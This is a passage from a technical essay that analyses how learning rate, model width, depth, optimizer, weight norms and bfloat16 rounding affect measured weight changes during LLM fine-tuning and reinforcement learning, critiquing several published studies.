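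If A starts random and B starts at zero, with a multiplier of 1/r, the intermediate numbers start at about 1. A step in B adds up r aligned products of size η, and the multiplier reduces the total to η, so this effect alone would not require the learning rate to depend on width. Once B is no longer zero, A also starts to move, and each of its steps shifts the intermediate numbers by about ηn. A step in B then changes the output by about η × ηn = η²n, which stays constant if η falls as 1/√n.

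In a model four times as wide, the learning rate should thus be a quarter as large for full fine-tuning but half as large for LoRA with a random A. The entries of the weight update still shrink by the same factor under both methods. Each entry of the LoRA update is an average of r products of a number from B and a number from A. Both numbers are proportional to η, so the entry is proportional to η², or 1/n. To place a LoRA run in the three-convention table, one has to square its learning rate first.

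The two LoRA matrices can also have different learning rates. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) analysed a toy linear model in *LoRA+* and showed that with a single learning rate, at least one of the matrices contributes less and less as the model's width n grows. They proposed lowering A's rate as 1/n and keeping B's constant, which improved accuracy by 1–2% in their experiments and made fine-tuning up to twice as fast. So the right LoRA learning rate might fall as 1/n, as 1/√n or not at all, depending on the initialization and on which matrix it applies to. In both recipes that initialize A randomly, the product of the two matrices' rates falls as 1/n.

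The theory of Chen and colleagues makes strong simplifying assumptions: only one layer trains, every update is a pure sign update, the loss comes from a single example, and the number of steps stays fixed as width and rank grow. It also describes only how the learning rate scales, not the constant factor, which can matter a great deal at real model sizes.

The experiments mostly vary LoRA's rank within a given model. With a random A and a multiplier of 1, quadrupling the rank should in theory halve the best learning rate, and across language and image models the best rate fell roughly as predicted. With a multiplier of 1/r, or with a random B, the best rate usually stayed within a factor of two across ranks. In most models, the best rate for a random B also matched the best rate for full fine-tuning.

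Each of these comparisons holds width fixed, so none of them tests the exponents on n. The closest to a test is the gap between the two kinds of LoRA in Llama-3.2-1B, where a random B needed a learning rate more than ten times lower than a random A with a multiplier of 1/r. The direction of that gap is consistent with one rate falling as 1/n and the other as 1/√n, but a gap at one width can't establish either trend.

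### A sweep from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), researchers at the company Baseten, tested the trend across widths directly in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They planned 1,008 runs on nine models: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. They used four datasets from Baseten's customers, and each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. They tried five learning rates for LoRA, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and four for full fine-tuning, from 0.000003 to 0.0001. Neighbouring rates were about a factor of three apart.

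In 970 of the runs, the fine-tuned model predicted held-out text better than the pretrained one. The other 38 were all LoRA runs at the highest learning rate, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

The best LoRA learning rate was about 0.001 at every size in both families. For full fine-tuning, it was near 0.00003. The researchers fitted a power law in which the best rate is proportional to 1/width^p, where p = 1 matches the theory's 1/n scaling and p = 0 means a constant rate. For full fine-tuning, p was 0.27 in Qwen3 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.75) and 0.00 in Llama (0.00 to 0.97). For LoRA, they couldn't distinguish p from zero in either family.

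The flat LoRA result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Width grows fivefold across the Qwen3 models, from 1,024 to 5,120. With the usual random A, and the same rank and multiplier in every model, the best learning rate should fall by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which is less than the gap between neighbouring rates in the sweep. The loss is also very flat near its minimum. Compared with tuning the rate for each case, using 0.001 everywhere raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms).

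The 1/n prediction for full fine-tuning fits less well. It implies that the learning rate falls by a factor of five across the Qwen3 models, which is more than a full step of the grid. The fitted exponent implies a factor of only about 1.5, and even the top of the interval implies 3.3. The Llama models are a weak test of the prediction because the widest is only twice as wide as the narrowest, but their interval also ends just below 1.

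The next table uses these exponents to show how the size of a single full fine-tuning step would change from the narrowest Qwen3 model to the widest, assuming aligned steps and typical weights of 1/√n.

| Exponent p | Learning rate | Relative change (Frobenius) | Relative change (spectral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bottom of the interval) | Unchanged | 2.2 times larger | 5 times larger |
| 0.27 (best fit) | Falls to 65% | 1.4 times larger | 3.2 times larger |
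| 0.75 (top of the interval) | Falls to 30% | Falls to 67% | 1.5 times larger |
| 1 (theory) | Falls to 20% | Falls to 45% | Unchanged |

At the best fit, a well-tuned step changes the widest model more than the narrowest by both measures, contrary to the idea that larger models change less. But the interval also includes a moderate fall in the Frobenius norm, so the sweep doesn't establish whether that norm rises or falls with width. The spectral change grows with width at every value in the interval, though perhaps by less than the table shows if the steps are poorly aligned.

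### Why the best rate falls so slowly

Imperfect alignment is one likely reason. In the derivation of the 1/n rule, the signs of the step match the hidden vector in every entry because the loss comes from one example. For full fine-tuning, each step in the Baseten sweep combined 16 or 64 examples, often with thousands of tokens each, so it couldn't match every hidden vector perfectly. With no alignment, the outputs would move by about η√n and the best rate would fall only as 1/√n. Partial alignment would put the exponent between 0.5 and 1. That range overlaps with the interval for Qwen3 but lies above the best fit.

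The best learning rate also falls more slowly than 1/n in some pretraining experiments. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the best rate was proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.22. They kept the ratio of width to depth fixed, so the number of parameters should grow roughly as the cube of width, which makes the best rate proportional to width to the power of about −0.67. When they then pretrained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, the single rate from their fit gave better benchmark results than rates transferred from a smaller model with muP.

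Another reason is that the theory describes which rates keep a step's effect from exploding or vanishing as width grows, whereas the sweep selects the rate with the lowest loss after one pass through 5,000 examples. That pass is only about 80 steps at a batch size of 64. In so short a run, the best rate might simply be one that moves the model far enough before the data runs out.

The highest learning rate at which training remains stable seems to fall with model size. At the top LoRA rate of 0.003, none of the 16 Llama-3.1-8B runs beat the pretrained model, and most of the other unstable runs were also in the larger models. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to larger models having lower optimal rates, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the best LoRA rate is roughly the same across model sizes. A lower limit on stable rates in larger models, with little change in the optimum,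 fits the evidence better.

Differences between datasets also make a trend with width hard to see. For full fine-tuning, the best learning rate differed by a factor of about two between the datasets with the fewest and the most tokens, which is larger than the 1.5-fold effect of width in the Qwen3 fit. Models in a family can also differ in more than width. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have the same width but different depths, and the theory for a single layer doesn't cover depth.

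Mechanism reuse doesn't help explain the slow decline. If larger models needed smaller changes to their features, the best rate would probably fall *faster* than 1/n. The evidence is too weak to refute reuse, since a larger model might also tolerate a higher rate than it needs.

### Learning rates in published recipes

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a learning-rate sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models. The researchers trained each model on the Tülu 3 instruction-following dataset, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and fitted the best learning rate as a function of model width. The Baseten team later used the same form of function. The trend with width differed between the Llama and Qwen models, but within each family it was the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning, with the LoRA rate always about 9.8 times higher.

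A fixed ratio is hard to explain theoretically. Thinking Machines describes a simple argument that the ratio should equal the width divided by 64 in its setup, or 16 at a width of 1,024 and 80 at 5,120. The rules that Chen and colleagues derived for full fine-tuning and for LoRA with a random A imply a slower rise, proportional to the square root of the width, or a factor of 2.2 over the same range. Neither trend appeared, and the company says it has no adequate explanation.

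In the Baseten sweep, the ratio was about 33 in both families. The real disagreement with 9.8 may be smaller, because the learning rates the Baseten researchers tried only allowed the ratio in any one comparison to be about 10, 33 or 100, with nothing in between. Their runs were also short, and Thinking Machines found signs that a ratio of about 15 works better in runs of fewer than a hundred steps.

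These are the rates that the recipes with published figures use.

| Recipe | Model sizes | Kind of training | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, recommended | 0.6B to 32B | LoRA, supervised | 0.001 at every size |
| O'Neill and colleagues, recommended | 0.6B to 32B | Full, supervised | 0.00003 at every size |
| O'Neill and colleagues, larger tests | 80B and 235B | Full, supervised | 0.00004 |
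| Shiromani, experiments | 0.5B and 7B | Full, supervised and DPO | 0.0000005 and 0.000005, both used at each size |
| OLMo-2 release, re-run by Shiromani | 1B | Full, DPO | 0.0000025 |

The 80B and 235B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. The researchers first trained the 80B model at a learning rate of 0.0001, which was too high. At 0.00004, full fine-tuning came within 0.003 nats of LoRA.

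All the recipes in the table that span several sizes keep the learning rate constant or nearly constant across them, so they belong in the first row of the three-convention table, where each step changes a wider model more. The rate varies much more with the kind of training than with model size. The OLMo-2 rate for DPO is a twelfth of the Baseten rate for supervised fine-tuning, so comparing one model's DPO update with a larger model's supervised update would give very little information about the effect of size.

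The same peak rate can also let the weights move by very different amounts. One pass through 5,000 examples takes 625 steps with batches of 8 and about 80 with batches of 64. Yet the Baseten researchers found that the best rate hardly depended on batch size. Their runs also used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the rate so that it averages about half its peak, whereas Thinking Machines kept the rate constant.

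The effect of width also depends on the optimizer. O'Neill and colleagues compared a version of Adam with Muon, an optimizer that reshapes each step so that it stretches every direction equally. A Muon step with spectral norm η has a Frobenius norm of η√n, so if weights have a typical size of 1/√n, the relative change is about η in both norms at any width. At a constant learning rate, both measures therefore stay flat as width grows under Muon, whereas they rise under Adam. On Qwen3-8B, Muon reached a slightly lower loss than Adam at a learning rate about three times lower.

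### Measured changes at more than one size

To interpret a measured trend in weight change, a researcher needs the distances at several sizes of one family, along with the learning rates, schedules and step counts that produced them. Shiromani comes closest to providing this. The Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters received the same training, 600 steps at the same learning rates, and Shiromani kept the weights in a number format precise enough that rounding didn't erase small updates. But Shiromani compares the two sizes by their leverage at equal distances, which doesn't show how far each model's weights moved in training.

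The larger model is four times as wide, so under the constant-rate convention its relative Frobenius change should be about twice the smaller model's after the same number of steps. This assumes that typical weights scale as 1/√n and that the steps cancel to the same degree in both models.

If the larger model moves twice as far in each step, it reaches any given distance earlier in training, after fewer examples. Leverage falls as supervised fine-tuning proceeds, so comparing the models at equal distance favours the larger one. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, leverage fell as roughly the 1.2 to 1.5 power of distance, so doubling the distance would reduce it by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8. If the models were compared after equal numbers of steps instead, the larger model's four- to sixfold advantage would shrink to somewhere between 1.5 and 2.6 times. For DPO, where the advantage was only 1.1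 to 2.7 times, it might disappear.

The other published measurements don't include the training details. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports the relative Frobenius change from post-training for each block of models from several families. For the Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the values ranged from 0.110 to 0.156. The larger model is 1.5 times as wide. With equal numbers of steps, using the same learning rate for both models would raise the larger model's relative change by a factor of about 1.2, and a rate inversely proportional to width would lower it by the same factor. Without the learning rates, we can't tell which to expect.

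Comparisons between versions of the same model suggest how much the recipe can matter. From the first version of Mistral to v0.3, the relative change from post-training fell by a factor of 23, though both models have 7 billion parameters and the same width. From Gemma 1 to Gemma 2, it fell by a factor of 12. The study doesn't control for model size or training procedure and treats these figures as purely observational. Even so, the 1/√n baseline alone would produce a 23-fold fall only if a model were more than 500 times as wide.

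None of these measurements can show whether larger models change less once the learning rate is taken into account. The Baseten sweep would be well suited to testing this, because it includes 288 full fine-tuning runs on the same four datasets, with the rate varied separately at each size. Anyone with the saved weights could compute both norms for every run and compare the models at their best rates. They could also check the assumption that steps cancel equally at every size by dividing the distance each model's weights moved by the sum of its learning rates over the run.

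## Relative change layer by layer

The layers of a single model share a width, a pretraining run and a number of fine-tuning steps, so comparing them avoids several problems that arise when comparing different models. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) compared layers in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some runs, Billa forced every layer to take steps of the same relative size.

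### Hidden vectors at seven depths

Billa ran 290 short texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the hidden vectors at seven depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to the output. Averaging over the positions in a text gives one vector per text. Each depth therefore yields two tables of numbers, X from before fine-tuning and Y from after it, with one row per text. Billa compared the tables in two ways:

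- Procrustes distance: centre both tables, scale each to a Frobenius norm of 1, rotate Y to match X as closely as possible, and take the Frobenius norm of what still differs. A value of 0 means that the tables are the same apart from a rotation, and √2 means that they are essentially unrelated.
- CKA (centred kernel alignment): work out how similar each text is to every other text in X, do the same in Y, and measure how well the two patterns of similarity agree. Perfect agreement gives 1, so the amount of change is 1 − CKA.

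Neither measure is affected by overall scaling, so the doubling update in the small-matrix example would score zero on both. Neither is affected by rotation, which is more debatable because the next layer's weights still fit the old orientation. Also, 290 texts is a small sample for hidden vectors with 768 or more entries, which can bias CKA.

Billa fitted a straight line to the seven values from each run. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training, which means that the hidden vectors changed more in layers closer to the output. When BERT-base, an older model, was trained further on its original task of filling in missing words, the Procrustes distance rose from 0.066 near the input to 0.330 at the output. All the runs used Wikipedia sentences, and none trained a model to follow instructions.

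This doesn't mean that the later layers' weights changed more, because each transformer block adds its output to the hidden vector it receives, so a change made early in the network is still there at later depths. When Billa froze the bottom half of the layers in one set of runs, the hidden vectors near BERT-base's input still moved by 0.058, almost as much as in the ordinary run. That change presumably came from the embeddings (the vectors that represent word fragments at the input), which were still training.

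The change also looks more concentrated by CKA than by Procrustes distance. For small changes, 1 − CKA grows roughly as the square of the Procrustes distance, so the smallest changes come out close to zero. In a language-modelling run on OPT-125m, the output accounted for nearly all of the change across the seven depths by CKA, but only 56% by Procrustes distance. Billa used CKA for the headline figure that 98–100% of the change in OPT and GPT-2 occurs in the final layer.

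### Steps of equal relative size

Later layers are closer to the loss and may receive larger gradients, so Billa tested whether larger steps alone explained the slope. After every Adam step, the training program rescaled each layer's step, without changing its direction, so that the ratio of its Frobenius norm to that of the layer's weights, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, was exactly 0.001.

Billa applied this control to five models with four objectives each. Two were forms of language modelling. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, were contrastive methods, which directly train the hidden vectors for two versions of the same sentence to be similar. The models had two kinds of block. In a sequential block, the attention part's output feeds into the feed-forward part. In a parallel block, both parts take the same hidden vector as input, and the block adds their outputs.

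In the language modelling runs and two later runs on larger models, the slope persisted after the control in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and in 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. Billa leaves one further positive slope, 0.018 for Pythia-160m, out of this count but includes it in another.

| Model | Blocks | Ordinary training | Equal relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
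| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Billa writes that the difference between architectures narrows at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, where both kinds of model have a positive slope. The gap does shrink, but it also reverses. OPT's slope is 0.296 higher at the smaller size, and Pythia's is 0.166 higher at the larger one. One run per model at two sizes is too little evidence to infer a trend.

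The zero for Pythia-160m is also misleading, because its Procrustes distance under the control rises and then falls, and a straight line fitted across the layers is flat. The distance was 0.373 near the input, 0.956 two-fifths of the way through and 0.479 at the output.

Equalizing the steps makes each step move every layer's weights by the same proportion of their size. Adam already cancels most differences in gradient size, so the control probably corrects mainly for other differences between layers, such as the size of their pretrained weights and how consistent their gradients are from batch to batch. It also undoes part of Billa's standard recipe, which lowers the learning rate by 5% per layer from top to bottom, so that the lowest layer of a 12-layer model trains at a little over half the top layer's rate. In the contrastive runs on models that predict the next word, gradients in the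 early layers were close to zero, and Billa suggests that the control amplified what was mostly noise into full-sized steps.

The control fixes the length of each step, but steps can cancel more in some layers than in others, so two layers can finish at very different distances from where they started. Over the 15,625 controlled steps of each OPT and Pythia run in the table, a layer would end up more than 15 times its own norm from its starting point if every step pointed the same way, but only about 12.5% of its norm away if the steps were unrelated.

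Billa chose the ratio of 0.001 to make the total change in the controlled runs comparable to that in the ordinary ones. But in the small models' language-modelling runs, the Procrustes distance averaged over the seven depths was two to five times larger with the control.

A relative change of 0.001 is at least the same kind of quantity in every block of one model, because the blocks all have the same shape, but not in models of different widths. If the step's stable rank is the same in both models and that of the weights grows with width, the conversion between the norms implies that a 0.001 step in OPT-1.3B (width 2,048) has about 1.6 times the relative spectral norm of one in OPT-125m (width 768). Billa matched the batch size and the number of steps across sizes and describes this as matching total "representational movement", but it actually matches the length of the path that the weights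 take, in the Frobenius norm. Billa notes that a control based on functional impact would be possible, though more demanding.

### Above 1.4 billion parameters

The larger models in the study had far fewer runs and less control.

| Model size | Ordinary training | Equal relative steps |
|---|---|---|
| 110M to 350M | Full fine-tuning and LoRA, four or five objectives | Five models, four objectives |
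| 1.3B and 1.4B | Full fine-tuning, two objectives | Language modelling only |
| 2.7B to 6.9B | LoRA only, two objectives | None |

Slopes for the larger models under ordinary training were all positive and fairly stable. For language modelling, they ranged from 0.179 to 0.219 for OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and from 0.131 to 0.174 for Pythia.

But Billa switched to LoRA at 2.7 billion parameters to fit the models into 24 gigabytes of memory, so the change in method coincides with the increase in size. *NormTune* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on long chains of reasoning, LoRA produced much smaller weight updates than full fine-tuning, especially in the early layers. On shorter tasks, the early layers did not lag in the same way.

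The amount of change can also differ when the slope stays the same. In Pythia-160m, LoRA halved the average Procrustes distance for language modelling compared with full fine-tuning, but the slope was 0.13 in both cases. Billa reports only slopes for the models above 350 million parameters, so we can't tell from the study whether their hidden vectors changed less overall.

### More layers, smaller changes in each

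Larger models usually have more blocks, and this alone can make each layer's change smaller. Suppose each of L blocks adds an update to the hidden vector, and fine-tuning changes each update by a vector of length δ. If these changes all point the same way, the final hidden vector moves by Lδ. If they point in unrelated directions, it moves by about √L × δ.

To move the final vector by a distance of 1, each block has to contribute 0.083 in a 12-layer model and 0.031 in a 32-layer model if the blocks' changes all point in the same direction. If the changes point in unrelated directions, the figures are 0.29 and 0.18. In both cases the deeper model needs a smaller change in each layer to move the final vector the same distance, and averaging over the layers doesn't correct for this.

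However, the final hidden vector may be longer in a deeper model. Most language models normalize this vector (divide it by its own typical size) before predicting the next word, so its movement matters only relative to its length. If the pretrained blocks add vectors of similar length in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows as √L, which cancels part of the effect. Here is how much smaller each block's change could be in a 32-layer model than in a 12-layer one, for the same relative change at the output.

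| Changes across blocks | Final vector has the same length | Final vector grows as √L |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Falls to 38% (1/L) | Falls to 61% (1/√L) |
| Unrelated | Falls to 61% (1/√L) | Unchanged |

If a block's output changes in proportion to the relative change in its weights, these are also the no-difference baselines for relative weight change per layer.

The best evidence on which cell applies comes from pretraining. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, an optimizer wrapper that holds the Frobenius norm of each matrix constant and makes every step a chosen fraction of that norm, so the learning rate is the relative step size. Across models of width 128 with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4, which is the gap between neighbouring rates in the sweep. A 1/√L rule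 would predict an 11-fold fall over that range, and a 1/L rule would predict a 128-fold fall.

That favours the bottom-right cell, where depth makes no difference. But the models were very narrow, had additional normalization layers, and started from random weights. Fine-tuning in a new behaviour, such as answering in French, might push many blocks in the same direction, making their changes more aligned. I would assume by default that the baseline does not change with depth, but a fall as steep as 1/√L is quite possible.

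The same paper's results for width do not fit the baseline well. In four-layer models with widths from 128 to 2,048, the best relative Frobenius step again varied by a factor of about 1.4, whereas under a 1/√n rule it would fall to a quarter of its value at the smallest width. This is unsurprising for Muon, whose steps stretch every direction equally. For Adam, it may mean that pretraining steps act on more directions in wider models, unlike the fine-tuning updates, which acted on few directions and whose stable rank stayed near 50.

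### One norm for the whole model

Some researchers put all the weights into a single norm, which mixes the blocks with the embeddings. The number of weights in the embeddings grows in proportion to width, while the number in each block grows as the square of the width, so embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model. Two of the OPT models that Billa used show how large the difference can be. (The counts leave out biases, normalization layers and position embeddings.)

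| | OPT-125m | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 4,096 |
| Blocks | 12 | 32 |
| Vocabulary | 50,272 | 50,272 |
| Weights in embeddings | 39 million | 206 million |
| Weights in blocks | 85 million | 6,442 million |
| Embeddings as a share of the total | 31% | 3% |

Suppose fine-tuning changes the blocks by 1% and the embeddings by 3% in both models, and typical weights have the same size throughout. The squared relative change of the whole model is then the average of the squared changes of its parts, weighted by their shares of the parameters. This gives √(0.31 × 3² + 0.69 × 1²), or about 1.9%, for OPT-125m and 1.1% for OPT-6.7B. The relative change of the whole model is 40% lower for OPT-6.7B, although its blocks and embeddings changed by the same percentages as those of OPT-125m.

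The bias can also make the single norm rise with model size, from 0.83% to 0.98% if the embeddings change by only 0.1%. The embeddings could change this little when the fine-tuning data contain only a small part of the vocabulary, since an input embedding gets no gradient from text that doesn't contain its word fragment.

Teaching a model a new language is more likely to produce large changes in the embeddings. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, trained a Qwen model on Tibetan and found that the embeddings and the output layer had the largest updates. They took this as a sign that adaptation was concentrated there. But they compared unscaled norms, which are larger for larger matrices. In both Qwen models the paper names, the embedding matrix has about 15 times as many entries as a feed-forward matrix, so the norm of its update would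 be almost four times as large even if every weight in the model changed by the same amount. The embeddings may well have changed most, but the relative change of each matrix would be better evidence.

Billa's control puts the embeddings in their own group, which avoids the worst of this problem. But it pools the matrices within each layer, so an attention matrix can still take much larger relative steps than the feed-forward matrices in the same layer.

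### What sets the size of the pretrained weights

Relative change divides by the norm of the pretrained matrix, and that norm depends on how developers ran the pretraining. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a setting that is often 0.1. Meanwhile, Adam's steps push the weights outwards. If the steps point in random directions, each one adds about η² to a weight's average squared size, and the decay removes about 2ηλ times that squared size. These balance when a typical weight has size

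√(η/2λ)

Wen and colleagues derived the same result for Adam with momentum, under the idealized assumption that gradients are pure noise. They tested it with two pretraining runs, the first with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the second with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The formula gives typical weights of 0.07 for the first and 0.14 for the second. The two models predicted text almost equally well, as measured by training loss, but the attention matrices they tracked had roughly twice the norm in the second run. An update of a given size would therefore be about half as large a relative change in the second model.

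Width affects the formula only through the learning rate and weight decay. At this balance, pretrained weights therefore shrink as 1/√n, as assumed, if developers lower the learning rate as 1/n and keep λ fixed. If they use the same learning rate and λ at every size, typical weights are the same at every width.

A run might also be too short to reach the balance. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing throughout training. Even decay that stops early can make the final norm smaller. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had weight decay only at the start of training finished with weight norms 60–66% as large as those of a model that had none. The same fine-tuning update would be 1.5 to 1.7 times larger relative to the smaller weights.

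In a model with normalization layers, some weights can be rescaled without changing what the model computes. A typical block normalizes the hidden vector, multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain, and passes the result to a weight matrix. Halving the gains and doubling the matrix leaves the function the same. If we then fine-tune the matrix in both versions with Adam at the same learning rate, the steps are equally long, but the vector entering the doubled matrix is half as large, so each step has half the effect on the output. The doubled version therefore changes half as much, both relative to its weights and in behaviour, even though the two versions have the same number of parameters and the same mechanisms.

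In this case, relative change tracks the effect on the function, but per-parameter change does not because it is the same in both versions. Wen and colleagues caution that many matrices in real language models are only approximately insensitive to scale, so neither measure is fully reliable.

Relative change can also include uniform shrinkage of the weights. With Billa's fine-tuning settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, decay alone would shrink the weights by about 0.3% over 15,625 steps. That is more than three times the total change that Shiromani measured for DPO on OLMo-2-1B, yet it would not change the output of a layer that is insensitive to scale. The study of temporary weight decay excludes this shrinkage by counting only the part of each step perpendicular to the existing weights.

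### The Marin models

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, ran into the denominator problem. The project pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model with a weight decay of 0.05 and a peak learning rate of 0.001, about three times the rate for OLMo 2 7B, and later raised the rate to 0.0017. If OLMo 2 used the common weight decay of 0.1, then by the formula above, Marin's typical weights would be about 2.6 times as large as OLMo 2's, even at the lower rate.

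The base model did well on standard benchmarks, but it was bad at following instructions after supervised fine-tuning with a recipe that had worked for the OLMo and Llama 3 base models. A much higher learning rate fixed many of the problems, as did corrections to how the team formatted conversations. The team fine-tuned the released model at a learning rate of 0.00017, nearly six times what the Baseten researchers recommend for full fine-tuning, though with much larger batches.

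To find the cause, the team pretrained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, then fine-tuned them all with the same recipe. Marin's *Experiment 950* reports their scores on the AlpacaEval benchmark, which are the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to those of a reference model.

| Pretraining schedule | Peak learning rate | Mean AlpacaEval score | Range over four runs |
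|---|---|---|---|
| Held high, then lowered at the end | 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Cosine | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.61 to 1.21 |
| Cosine | 0.0003 | 1.10 | 0.83 to 1.28 |

Models that received more total learning rate over pretraining ended with larger weights, and their final losses were very similar. The model with the largest weights also had a slightly higher loss during fine-tuning and the lowest average score. The scores are weak evidence because all three models won about 1% of comparisons or less, their ranges nearly touch or overlap, and each schedule had only one pretrained model.

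The team concludes from this that larger weights "likely" need more or larger updates before the model's behaviour changes. This is a conjecture, because the schedules could have changed other things besides the weight norms, and the team didn't vary the fine-tuning rate for each model. A direct test would be to double one model's matrices, halve the matching gains, and fine-tune the original and rescaled versions with the same recipe.

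The project had considered another explanation for the 8-billion model, that its learning rate was still too high when pretraining ended. Lowering it further did improve fine-tuning results, but weight norms also fall as the learning rate falls, so this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Tuning the fine-tuning learning rate for each model can remove the disadvantage of a high pretraining rate. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (*Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each at rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001. The models whose learning rate was never lowered during pretraining predicted text worse before fine-tuning, but afterwards they beat the best of the others by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 points at the larger. The peak pretraining rate was only 0.0003, so these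 models' weights may never have grown as large as Marin's. Still, the result suggests that Marin's trouble came from a mismatch between the model and the fine-tuning recipe rather than from lasting damage.

Weight decay seems to affect fine-tuning through more than the size of the weights. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models with up to 4 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if they were pretrained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1. That fits Marin's conjecture, since more decay means smaller weights. But the advantage remained when Han and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate, and they point to other effects of weight decay, including hidden vectors that separate categories more cleanly.

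Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to many kinds of modification, including fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A relative change of 1% may therefore affect a model with long pretraining more than one of the same size with shorter pretraining.

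## Counting the weights that stay fixed or can be dropped

Some researchers count weights instead of measuring how far the weights moved. They report the share of weights that training left unchanged, or the share of a weight update that they could delete afterwards without harming the model. In the best-known comparisons, both shares were higher in larger models. This doesn't by itself show that larger models needed less change, because the first share depends on the number format and the learning rate, and the second rises with width as errors average out over more terms.

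### Reinforcement learning that leaves most weights unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared ten released models before and after reinforcement learning, in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). They included DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning, and counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001.

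| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 86.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |

Across all ten models, the share of unchanged weights ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is striking because its developer trained it for more than 8,000 steps, starting directly from a base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues note that larger models in a family tend to have more unchanged weights, although they didn't always know the training settings. The two Tülu models are the only pair in their main comparison that differ in size but not in family or method.

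They then repeated two training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did slightly better than the models from the first runs, scoring 41.9% instead of 40.3% on average after DPO and 72.2% instead of 69.8% on mathematics after reinforcement learning. More than 90% of the new models' weights matched those from the first runs to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001.

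Mukherjee and colleagues think that so few weights change mainly because the training data resemble what the model would already write. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a filtered selection of its own answers, 91.2% of weights stayed the same, even though this was supervised training. Only 6.8% stayed the same in a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with DPO on unfamiliar data. (The paper's text attributes the 6.8% to Zephyr-7b-beta, but its table lists 7.7% for that model.) Removing two common safeguards against large changes lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

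### How bfloat16 hides small changes

All these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of 0.01 lies between 1/128 and 1/64, where neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that gap, about 0.00003, is lost to rounding. The smallest change large enough to alter a stored weight is between 1/512 and 1/256 of that weight, depending on where it falls between two powers of two.

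At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, an Adam step is about the same size and therefore does not show up in any weight larger than 512 × 0.000003, or about 0.0015. Most weights in language models are several times larger.

Rounding can also explain an exception that Mukherjee and colleagues noticed. The unchanged weights were spread evenly over nearly all matrices, but the normalization layers hardly changed. The gains in these layers usually start at 1, and just above 1 the smallest change that survives rounding is 0.0039. A change that large would take 1,300 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction.

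The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 also hides some changes. For weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can take a new stored value and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise this tolerance and use a test equivalent to checking whether the stored value is identical. On a newer set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

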